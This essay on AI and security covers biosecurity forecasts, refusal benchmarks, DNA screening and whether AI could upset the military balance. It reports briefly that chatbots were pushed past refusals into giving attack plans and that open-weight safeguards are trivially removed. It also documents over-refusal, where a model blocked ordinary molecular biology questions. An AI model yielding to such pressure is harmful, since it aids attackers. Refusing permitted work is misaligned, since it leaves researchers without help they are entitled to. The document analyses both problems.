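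The conditional forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The experts put the risk at 1.5% given a high score on a written test, but at only 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus, which would be far more alarming. They may have taken the score as a sign of broad ability that would also help trained scientists. It is at least as likely that people estimate very small probabilities inconsistently, in which case the difference between the two figures is not meaningful.

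Most participants thought no model would match the top virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio checked. Taken literally, the experts' estimate given that result puts the risk for 2028 at 1.5%.

A later survey shows no sign of such a jump. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in connection with the Active Site trial. Although o3's result was public by then, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different respondents, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it is a reason to distrust the 1.5% figure.

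The forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. Both surveys covered human-caused outbreaks in general, and Parry and colleagues explicitly included laboratory accidents, so deliberate attacks account for only part of the 0.3% median.

The virologists did worst at predicting the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40% with AI models. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual results. With only 17 virologists, the gap could be due to chance, but specialists may underestimate how hard their routine work is for a beginner. If so, expert testimony that a model's advice would be enough for a novice deserves somewhat less weight.

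Of the original 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but some of that agreement may be conformity, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results.

Parry and colleagues then asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. This would make sense if, for example, a third of the risk depended on what novices can do in a laboratory and the rest came from accidents, trained scientists and states. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon, predicting that 7%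 of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. However, forecasters had also expected progress on the virology test to come much later than it did.

### Do the models refuse?

Developers themselves try to reduce the risk by making their models refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio tests this with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by specialists with PhD-level expertise. A model should refuse ordinary users' prompts about topics that could lead to a catastrophe, or about risky research that SecureBio thinks only verified scientists should be able to discuss. It should answer the other prompts, which are about harmless or borderline biology.

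Companies' models differ a good deal in how often they refuse hazardous prompts. In tests from early October to early November, reported in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of such prompts, while Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to around 80%. An attacker can choose between models, so the most permissive capable model matters more than the average.

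The scores also change after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the hazardous prompts to refusing 74%. Almost all of the later refusals came from a filter that blocked the request before the user got an answer, whereas the earlier ones came from the model itself. SecureBio concludes that Google added or tightened a layer of protection around the model. A company's system card describes the safeguards at launch, but they can become stronger or weaker within months, so a government that relies on the card needs somebody to keep testing.

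Ordinary users' experience is less encouraging than Claude's score. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards. The participants were novices with no practice at evading filters. However, they were using models from 2025, and several companies have since tightened their safeguards. "Dual-use" also covers a great deal of biology that students need, so although refusals seldom got in the way of that kind of work, the figure does not show that nine in ten novices could get help with a weapon.

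The US testing centre CAISI and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale has tested about 30 models on it. According to FedScoop, the models were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached 67%. They often differed from the experts in assessing how serious a question's dual-use potential was, and they usually answered even the questions they identified as dual-use.

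Answering is often right, because a chemist asking how to make a compound normally has a good reason. The more worrying result is that the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. If this result is right, making the models refuse more often would mostly inconvenience chemists, and developers would do better to improve how well the models distinguish dangerous requests from useful ones. Scale has an interest in the government wanting more tests like this, because it builds them for a living and told FedScoop that it could easily repeat the exercise in other fields.

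Both benchmarks measure how a model responds to a fixed set of questions, not how well it resists someone determined to get an answer. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, the US Government Accountability Office (2026) reported that four widely used consumer chatbots first refused its testers and then produced plans for non-biological attacks.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

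A model's refusals matter much less once a comparable model is free to download. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes tests in which her team found several open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards was cheap and, in her words, "pretty trivial". She thinks many capable actors could do it.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate is based on general tests, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. If it is similar, a company that guards a new capability perfectly delays its spread by about three months.

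A company with a closed model can tighten a filter overnight, ban an account or warn the police about a pattern of requests. After an open release it can't do any of this, because the copies are on other people's machines and it can't see the conversations. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can stop distributing the model, but everyone who already has a copy can keep it. Guerra hopes for safeguards that survive tampering but is unsure whether anyone will ever build them. She adds that closed models aren't tamper-proof either.

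The next developer can use the marginal-risk argument as an excuse, since one more open model adds little risk when a similar one is already available. The first open release at a given level of ability is therefore the important decision, and it is made when the least evidence exists about what the model can do. Waiting also has drawbacks, because open models support independent research and let organisations run AI without depending on a supplier. Guerra calls them a central part of the field.

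### Screening orders for DNA

Even with a model's full help, an attacker still needs biological material. Suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and physical capability. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but others do not.

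American policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening has changed repeatedly. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first published voluntary guidance in 2010, and Biden's Executive Order 14110 made a later version a condition of federal research funding. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), records that the White House issued the detailed rules in April 2024. It also records that a new order by President Trump told agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace them, and the replacement took eighteen months.

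The United States issued new rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on Science magazine's reporting. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from government-approved suppliers, which have to verify customers' identity and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and should all apply by October 2027. 王 calls this the first such requirement, but the 2024 rules had set a similar condition. The bigger change may be in enforcement. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening a real advance.

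The policy's critics mostly want it to go further. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes it but thinks some of its wording is vague and would let certain risky orders escape the checks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it applies only within the United States and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any. The rules on benchtop machines cover only new ones, and the many already in laboratories remain in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines but does not require it.

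The largest gap is that the policy applies only to people with federal grants, which few would-be terrorists have. If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters, a trained scientist in a government laboratory can be the danger, but the policy does not cover a novice using a chatbot. Esvelt hopes that suppliers who have to screen some customers will find it easier to screen them all. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, calls the system workable for federally funded science and wants Congress to extend it to everyone else.

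Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would force the government to act on screening, and the House has a narrower bill. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter that GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) presents as a rare point of consensus. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their support is welcome, but screening would require little of them because DNA suppliers would do the work.

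Foreign suppliers are a harder problem, because a customer whom an American company turns away could try a country with looser rules. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies could be persuaded to screen without a treaty, since they would have a commercial reason to do so if access to the American market depended on it. But a small supplier that sells only at home would have no such reason, and one permissive supplier may be enough for an attacker.

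AI also complicates screening, because a supplier that looks for sequences resembling a known pathogen could miss a new AI-generated design that does the same harm. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote at the start of October that the American standard was about to start judging sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble. That is the right aim, but biologists often can't tell what an unfamiliar sequence does from reading it, and the government had not yet published the guidance it had promised suppliers. NIST, the standards institute that must supervise the new policy, has a lot to do in a short time, and Endy is unsure whether it will get the funding it needs.

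Nobody has measured how many attackers screening would stop, and the best support for screening is indirect. Aum Shinrikyo avoided legitimate microbe collections, and forecasters expected a large benefit, though from universal screening and closed models combined.

### RAND's nine layers

Each control can fail, so RAND has proposed using several at once. Guerra and her colleagues wrote the strategy for an extreme case, a pandemic at least ten times as large as COVID-19. Guerra said on RAND's podcast that such a pandemic is easier to imagine than it sounds, because the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, compared with about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19.

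The strategy, as RAND summarised it in August 2026, has nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and tools, including through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems.
- One extends screening to more of the products, and the customers who buy them, that could go into a weapon.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.
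- Three deter attacks through early warning, tracing an attack to its source and responding quickly to outbreaks.

Guerra and colleagues expect different measures to work on different attackers. A lone attacker with little money may give up when a model refuses to help or a supplier asks questions. A state can get round both obstacles, but it may hold back if it expects others to trace the attack or to contain the outbreak quickly. This deterrence is weaker against a group that wants to be known for the attack or doesn't care what happens afterwards.

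How much several layers of controls reduce the risk depends on whether the same attackers get past each one. Suppose four layers each stop half of all attackers. If getting past one layer doesn't change the odds of getting past the next, one attacker in 16 gets through all four. If the same skilled half gets past every layer, one in two gets through, and the other three layers add nothing. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. This favours combining measures that fail for different reasons over adding more filters of the same kind.

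Sharing warning signs is the most original part of the plan and probably the hardest. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that an AI company's monitoring flags that person along with one innocent user in 1,000. Investigators would face about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker. If a DNA supplier independently flags the same attacker and one innocent customer in 1,000, only about one innocent person per attacker would have both flags. RAND makes this point without numbers, saying that signals that look ambiguous separately can form a clear pattern together. However, both companies would flag legitimate virologists, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. Companies would also have to share information about their customers, which is one reason the plan calls for legal clarification.

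RAND's public statements differ in how strongly they describe the threat. In the press release, Guerra says that AI "is lowering" the barriers to biological weapons, while the RAND report says that it "might" lower them. She was more reassuring when Owens (2026) interviewed her for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, saying that AI in biology is advancing fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

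The case for starting now holds whichever of these is right. Some of the measures will take years to build, and faster outbreak response would also help against natural epidemics. Gronvall argues similarly for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which are useful whatever caused the outbreak. Measures that only restrict AI are harder to justify on uncertain evidence, because they lack this wider benefit if the threat turns out to be small. Several of the nine measures also lose much of their value if the United States acts alone.

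### What researchers pay

Scientists with ordinary questions run into these controls most often. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of BioTIER's harmless and borderline prompts. A week later it answered 56.7%, and its refusal rate for hazardous prompts barely changed, so at least some of the earlier refusals had evidently added very little safety. Anthropic wrote in November that it had been reducing false alarms. Grok 4.7 answered nearly all the harmless prompts, but also far more of the hazardous ones.

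bede.im (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, describes what this looks like in practice. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, who work on sequencing microbes, asked several models to research a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and so did four open-weight models, two of which Quick graded higher than Opus 5. It was one question, chosen and marked by the people who were annoyed about the refusals, so it says little about which model is better. Constantinides also reports that an earlier Claude had refused to explain basic terms in genetics in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

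Such refusals may also weaken security. Constantinides advises colleagues to keep a backup model for tasks that Claude refuses, and the obvious backups are open-weight models. If legitimate biologists move to models that run on their own machines, developers no longer see what normal research looks like, which makes unusual requests harder to recognise.

Esvelt expects the new American policy on DNA screening to create a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at universities and institutes. Restrictions on data could be a greater burden, because biologists have long published their results for anyone to use, and the open datasets that worry Guerra are also helping researchers find new drugs.

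Guerra would address most of these problems through managed access, which gives verified scientists the strongest tools and most sensitive data and everyone else a restricted version. Researchers already share human genome data this way, mainly to protect privacy. Verification is harder on scientists at small or little-known institutions, who may have no one to vouch for them. Checking someone's identity also doesn't reveal their intentions, as Anthropic's five cases from September had already shown.

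## The case that AI could upset the military balance suddenly

Managed access and DNA screening can do little about a rival state that builds its own models and runs its own laboratories. States usually have time to adjust to each other's new weapons. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in April 1915, opened a wide gap in the Allied line, but the Allies soon had masks, and by September the British were using gas themselves. Some people think AI could upset the military balance before other states can adjust.

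Mitre's "wonder weapon" would have to appear quickly, be decisive and take effect before rivals could match or counter it. Meeting all three conditions would be hard. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

### A cyber strike with no reply

Mitre asked senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as today's top 1%. For such a model to make possible the unanswerable first cyber strike on his list of problems, four things would have to be true:

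- The attacker knows of weaknesses, unknown to the victim, in nearly every system the victim could use to reply.
- The attacks all work, at about the same time.
- The victim notices nothing beforehand.
- The victim has no manual or disconnected systems to fall back on.

AI probably helps most with finding the weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that cyber operations have not had strategic effects mainly because human experts are scarce, and that AI will ease the shortage. RAND's tests already point that way. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found offensive capabilities much more widely available than a year earlier. But a defender with a similar model can search its own networks for the same flaws. The attacker's advantage then lasts only as long as its lead in AI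 plus the time the defender takes to make repairs, which can be long for old military equipment.

Making every attack work is much harder. If the victim could retaliate through 100 separate systems and each attack has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37%. To have a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker needs each attack to work 99.9% of the time, without having rehearsed on the real targets. Shared software changes this, because a single flaw might disable many systems at once. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists such common-mode failures as a feature of cyber conflict. However, a plan that depends on a shared flaw can fail if a routine update removes it.

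Speed would help an attacker most by leaving less time for its preparations to be discovered. Suppose the attacker has to plant code in 100 systems in advance, and each plant has a 1% chance of discovery per month. The chance that all of them stay hidden is about 37% after one month and 0.2% after six. If AI cut the preparation to three days, the chance would be about 90%. This is perhaps the best argument that AI could make a disabling strike feasible for the first time, although a defender's AI might also get better at spotting intruders.

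The weakest part of the scenario is its assumption that the victim has no fallback. When hackers cut off electricity to some 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. Armed forces can also keep their most important systems off outside networks, which makes it much harder to attack everything at once. Isolated systems can still be breached, as when the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's enrichment plant, which was not connected to the internet.

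Even a perfect strike of this kind would disable only the victim's cyber forces. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. The political scientist James Fearon argues that damage to command and communications would be temporary, so an attacker who wanted to remove a nuclear threat permanently would have to follow up with physical attacks or overthrow the victim's government. He makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

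A temporary advantage in one region is a more plausible danger than a strike that disarms a great power, and it might be all an attacker needs. Mitre spoke of upsetting the balance "in key theaters", and a few days of confusion might be enough to seize an island. Fearon accepts that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that if only one side could disable its enemy's command systems, this could greatly help its conventional operations in the short run. But if both sides had penetrated each other's networks, neither could be confident that its own equipment would work, and Fearon thinks this might make both a little less willing to start a war.

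### Could AI find the submarines?

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by making sure that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise strike to destroy some of the attacker's cities. It keeps many of these weapons on submarines and lorries, which are hard to find partly because each sensor picks up only faint or occasional traces of them. An AI that combined data from thousands of sensors might be able to track them.

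In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. If one side could find all of the other's submarines and mobile missiles, retaliation would no longer be certain, and the weaker side would have reason to fear any crisis.

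The attacker would still have to destroy everything it found, or shoot down whatever the victim launched afterwards. Suppose a first strike destroys 95 of 100 missiles, and the attacker's defences have a four-in-five chance of stopping each of the rest. The chance that at least one gets through is 67%, and one missile could destroy a city. If the strike destroys 99, the chance is still 20%.

Fearon concludes that AI is very unlikely to give a leader enough confidence to try. He allows for systems far beyond human ability and asks what even they could not do:

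- They could not rehearse. A disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps working together, and nobody can test it in real conditions, so nobody can estimate its chance of success reliably.
- They could not predict a choice that a commander makes by tossing a coin in private.
- They might not be able to combine the sensor data at all. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that the problem is too complex for any computer, and that the defender can make it harder with decoys.
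- They could not break into a system they have no way to reach, so a worried state can disconnect its nuclear command more thoroughly.

The defender can also change how it hides or delivers its weapons. Fearon mentions a suggestion that missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop, apparently in part because it worries about American defences.

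Geist's argument from complexity is less conclusive than it sounds. Mathematical limits of this kind often apply to exact answers in the hardest cases, and a navy could act on a good approximation. But an approximation that misses one submarine may be useless to a navy that needs to find them all, so Geist's practical conclusion still holds even if the theoretical argument is too strong. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, also recommends that American forces use AI for deception, which would make no sense if AI helped only the side that searches.

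Fearon argues that the stronger side tends to win conflicts between conventional forces, but that conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger one. The United States can't safely invade North Korea, for example, despite having a far larger economy. If he is right, neither better drones nor rapid economic growth would let a state with AGI conquer a nuclear rival.

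His argument is weaker for the period before the victim adapts. He concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces as they are deployed today. Some countermeasures, such as decoys, may be quick, but new submarines take years to build. A country with only a few launchers also has less margin for losses than Russia or the United States. The quick measures may also be dangerous. Missiles that need no contact after launch, for example, are harder to hack but impossible to call off.

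### How a short lead could become a long one

Any single weapon may have a counter. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider individual weapons less important than the ability to keep developing and fielding breakthroughs faster than anyone else. They expect this ability to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement and so helps build its successor.

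Wildeford and Delaney object that no country may ever get far enough ahead. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. A reply posted under their article defends *Superintelligence Strategy* on the grounds that a six-month lead can matter much more or much less depending on how fast the leader is advancing.

Suppose the leader automates its research and progress becomes ten times as fast. When the follower reaches the same stage six months later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the follower then speeds up equally, that gap in progress stays the same, but it grows if each improvement also makes the next one faster.

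Bottlenecks would greatly reduce this effect. If a quarter of the research consists of experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast AI researchers would make the whole process only four times as fast, and a six-month lead would equal two years of ordinary progress instead of five. The follower might also steal the leader's model. According to Wildeford and Delaney, China could very likely have done so in 2025 if it had wanted to, and a theft would immediately erase most of the lead.

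A lead in research also has to be turned into a lead in weapons. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant design for a drone swarm, which would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Adopting a technology may therefore matter more than inventing it. Software is the main exception, because it can be copied without building a factory. If a research lead ever quickly became a military one, it would probably happen first in cyber operations.

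Automated research would also make military effects much harder to foresee. If research were ten times as fast, a decade of ordinary progress would happen between one annual US threat assessment and the next, and analysts would have few intermediate systems to learn from.

This uncertainty can make the argument impossible to test, because when a sceptic finds a flaw in one imagined weapon, proponents can always reply that AI will invent another. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He instead asks what a superintelligence could not do, which is more useful to planners, though it cannot warn them about weapons that fall within those limits. RAND has tried to prepare people for surprise through exercises in which participants face an AI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite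 Potential*).

### Acting on a rival's expected gain

A wonder weapon could cause a war even if it never exists, because states may act on what they expect a rival to gain. Mitre warned of this instability. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether a state might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival.

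Suppose a leader thinks that attacking a rival's AI projects would start a war but have a 50% chance of stopping the projects, and that domination by the rival would be ten times as bad as the war. On a simple calculation, the attack looks worthwhile if the leader puts the chance of domination without an attack above 20%. Even if Fearon is right that such domination is impossible, that would prevent the war only if the leader believed him.

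Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, makes a similar point about beliefs but sees war as less inevitable. He argues that a leader with a motive to attack will do so only if deterrence fails and the leader expects to be better off afterwards. Rather than attack, China might let American companies do the expensive work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster than the United States. It would then have good reason not to damage the American laboratories it was learning from.

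Even specialists who fear such a war disagree about whether slowing down would help. Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, answers that competition makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a state that expects an overwhelming advantage has a strong reason to hide its progress.

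Preparation can itself look threatening. Mitre advises the US government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to have plans in case China gets ahead. This is prudent, since a state that has never looked for such weapons will be poor at recognising one. But if Beijing learns of the search, it will struggle to tell whether Washington wants to defend against a wonder weapon or build one.

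### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to use this fear to keep the peace. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive to retaliate. Under their "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, neither side tries to dominate through AI because the other would strike first, sabotaging the project before it succeeded.

A state would begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think this threat is already credible because advanced AI needs vast, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, depends on fragile chip supply chains, and often has poor security.

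*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments build an orderly system of deterrence on the vulnerability of AI projects to attack. Rivals would discuss which projects they found intolerable, agree on steps of escalation, and let each other check what their data centres were doing. They would build the centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival suspected a bid for dominance.

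The most practical objection is that states may not see enough to know when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, points out that chips and data centres are only rough signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less computing than they expected. A state might mistake a new cloud service for a bid for dominance and attack it, or miss a new algorithm and do nothing. Brundage also doubts that external signs reveal what a data centre is being used for. Spying could help, but a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it too.

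Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections would reduce it. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice. Their first point is fair, but under MAIM states would carry out early sabotage based on what they think they see, so a false alarm does more harm than it would under a policy of waiting, unless the inspections are already working.

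On red lines, Wildeford and Delaney object that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A country can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a large number of AIs doing research without people. They add that deterrence often works with vaguer lines. For example, no rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would prompt a nuclear response.

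A laboratory could still easily approach a threshold set at full automation without crossing it. If it left one-tenth of its research to humans, it could in principle work up to ten times as fast as before, and its government could truthfully deny that any recursion was taking place. A useful threshold would have to be set lower, but it would then cover work that companies regard as ordinary business.

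The hardest problem with threatening sabotage is escalation. An attack on American data centres could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to that of nuclear war. The sabotage might also fail, or only delay a project until its owner rebuilt the data centre. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that the threat may not deter anyone, because a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it destroyed.

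Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state need only give up its most dangerous AI methods, and that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It forces the rival to spend money on protection, slows its research and reveals how far the rival is willing to go. They regard the pursuit of total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They make a reasonable case that sabotage could delay a rival, but offer much weaker evidence that it would keep the peace, because a rival that believed it was months from being safe from sabotage might speed up instead.

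Other RAND researchers propose making an attack less tempting instead of threatening one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. They draw on the Cold War, when forces that could survive a first strike reduced the pressure on both sides to strike early.

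Their advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Mitre has warned that progress on one of AGI's security problems can make another worse. Backup data centres, for example, would make a rival less confident that sabotage would work, but the rival might attack before they were finished.

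## The case that adoption and economic strength decide the balance

A state has reason to sabotage a rival's data centres only if reaching AGI first would bring a large and lasting advantage. Many scholars of military innovation doubt that it would. They think being first has usually mattered less than being able to pay for a technology, train people to use it and reorganise around it, which takes years. Mitre made the same point to senators and cited *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz.

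### What it costs to adopt an innovation

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts that the spread of a military innovation will depend on its financial cost and its organisational demands. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes most of what goes into it. The organisational demands depend on how far an armed force has to change its recruitment, training, promotion and idea of its main task. Horowitz expects a force to cope better with such change if it experiments a lot, defines its main task broadly and is fairly young.

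If an innovation is expensive but easy to fit into existing forces, rich states adopt it and the leading powers gain. If it is cheap but disruptive, newcomers gain because they have less to unlearn. An innovation that is both expensive and disruptive stays with a few states for a long time, and one that is cheap and easy to fit in spreads so fast that no state keeps a lead.

The aircraft carrier was expensive and disruptive. Britain commissioned the first one with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, and in 1921 a British mission went to Japan to train naval pilots. By 1941 Japan and the United States were ahead of Britain. Most navies never had carriers because they lacked the money, but Britain could afford them, and its difficulty was mainly organisational. The new Royal Air Force had taken over the navy's aircraft in 1918, the navy did not get full control back until 1939, and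 many admirals saw carriers as scouts for the battleships. The US Navy kept its own pilots and tested carriers in large exercises. From 1926 American law also reserved command of carriers for aviators, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly.

The theory fits this history well but does not explain who won, because industry decided which of the countries that had adopted carriers could keep fighting with them. Japan was as good at carrier warfare as anyone in December 1941, when six of its carriers attacked Pearl Harbor. It lost four of the six at Midway the following June and could not replace ships or trained crews nearly as fast as the United States, which commissioned more than a dozen large carriers before the war ended.

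Horowitz applied his theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which begins with Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Horowitz thought AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon. If civilian companies drove its development, military uses might spread quickly and leave the first mover with only a short lead. But if civilian AI proved hard to adapt for war, the richest powers might keep their lead for longer.

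I think the theory is most useful here when applied to particular uses of AI. A cheap drone that recognises its own targets requires few changes, so nearly everyone should get it. A headquarters that gives most of its planning to AI may also pay little for the software, but hundreds of officers would lose the jobs they built their careers on, so far fewer armed forces are likely to manage it.

### Why invention may matter less than training

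In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. Such a technology has many uses, keeps improving, and brings its full benefits only after people have changed how they work. Ding argues that spreading it requires large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. His account differs from the common view that countries rise by dominating the most important new industry.

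Ding's best example is the period before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the leading economy. American firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many more industries, and American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers to help them. He makes a similar argument about the late twentieth century, when Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but the United States used computers more widely.

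If Ding is right, an analyst who wants to know which country will gain most from AI should count the people in each country who can adapt existing models to ordinary work, rather than look only at its best laboratory. But his theory is about economic growth over decades, and military power does not always follow economic growth. The Soviet Union kept up with the United States in nuclear weapons for decades, despite having a much smaller economy, by concentrating its best people and factories on defence.

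AI may also supply some of the skill that Ding thinks countries have to teach. A model that can do a competent engineer's work would let a country with few engineers catch up faster than American colleges could have in 1900. People have also taken up AI unusually fast. OpenAI's researchers estimated in February 2026 that about one person in ten was using large models, a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared. But the number of users may be a poor guide to how far AI has changed the work. The same researchers point out that factories first used electricity simply to replace their central source of power, and that most of the benefit came later, when owners redesigned the factories.

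### OpenAI's paper and the marine chronometer

Those estimates come from *AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, published by OpenAI. They argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than any particular weapon. They expect AI's main effects to be indirect too, through changes in how states deter attacks, which resources they depend on, and how well they understand their rivals.

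Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, many of whom had held senior national security posts. Several saw adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Horowitz was one of the 18, so the paper is not fully independent support for his theory.

The paper gives most attention to computing power as a possible source of national strength. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, while the Pentagon's research and testing budget for 2025 was about $140 billion. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. They don't claim to know, and they warn that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI. OpenAI would benefit if governments came to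 see computing as a vital resource, so this part of the argument deserves extra scrutiny.

One proposal compares countries by how much AI output of a given quality they can sustain and how long they would take to turn their computing to national purposes in an emergency. The first measure has the weakness Marshall saw in counts of tanks, because it doesn't show what anyone would do with the output. The second comes closer to measuring adoption.

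Pruet and colleagues' main historical analogy is the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough at sea for sailors to work out their longitude. They write that it was created for commercial navigation and transformed trade and naval warfare, so that nations once safe from European navies "soon no longer were".

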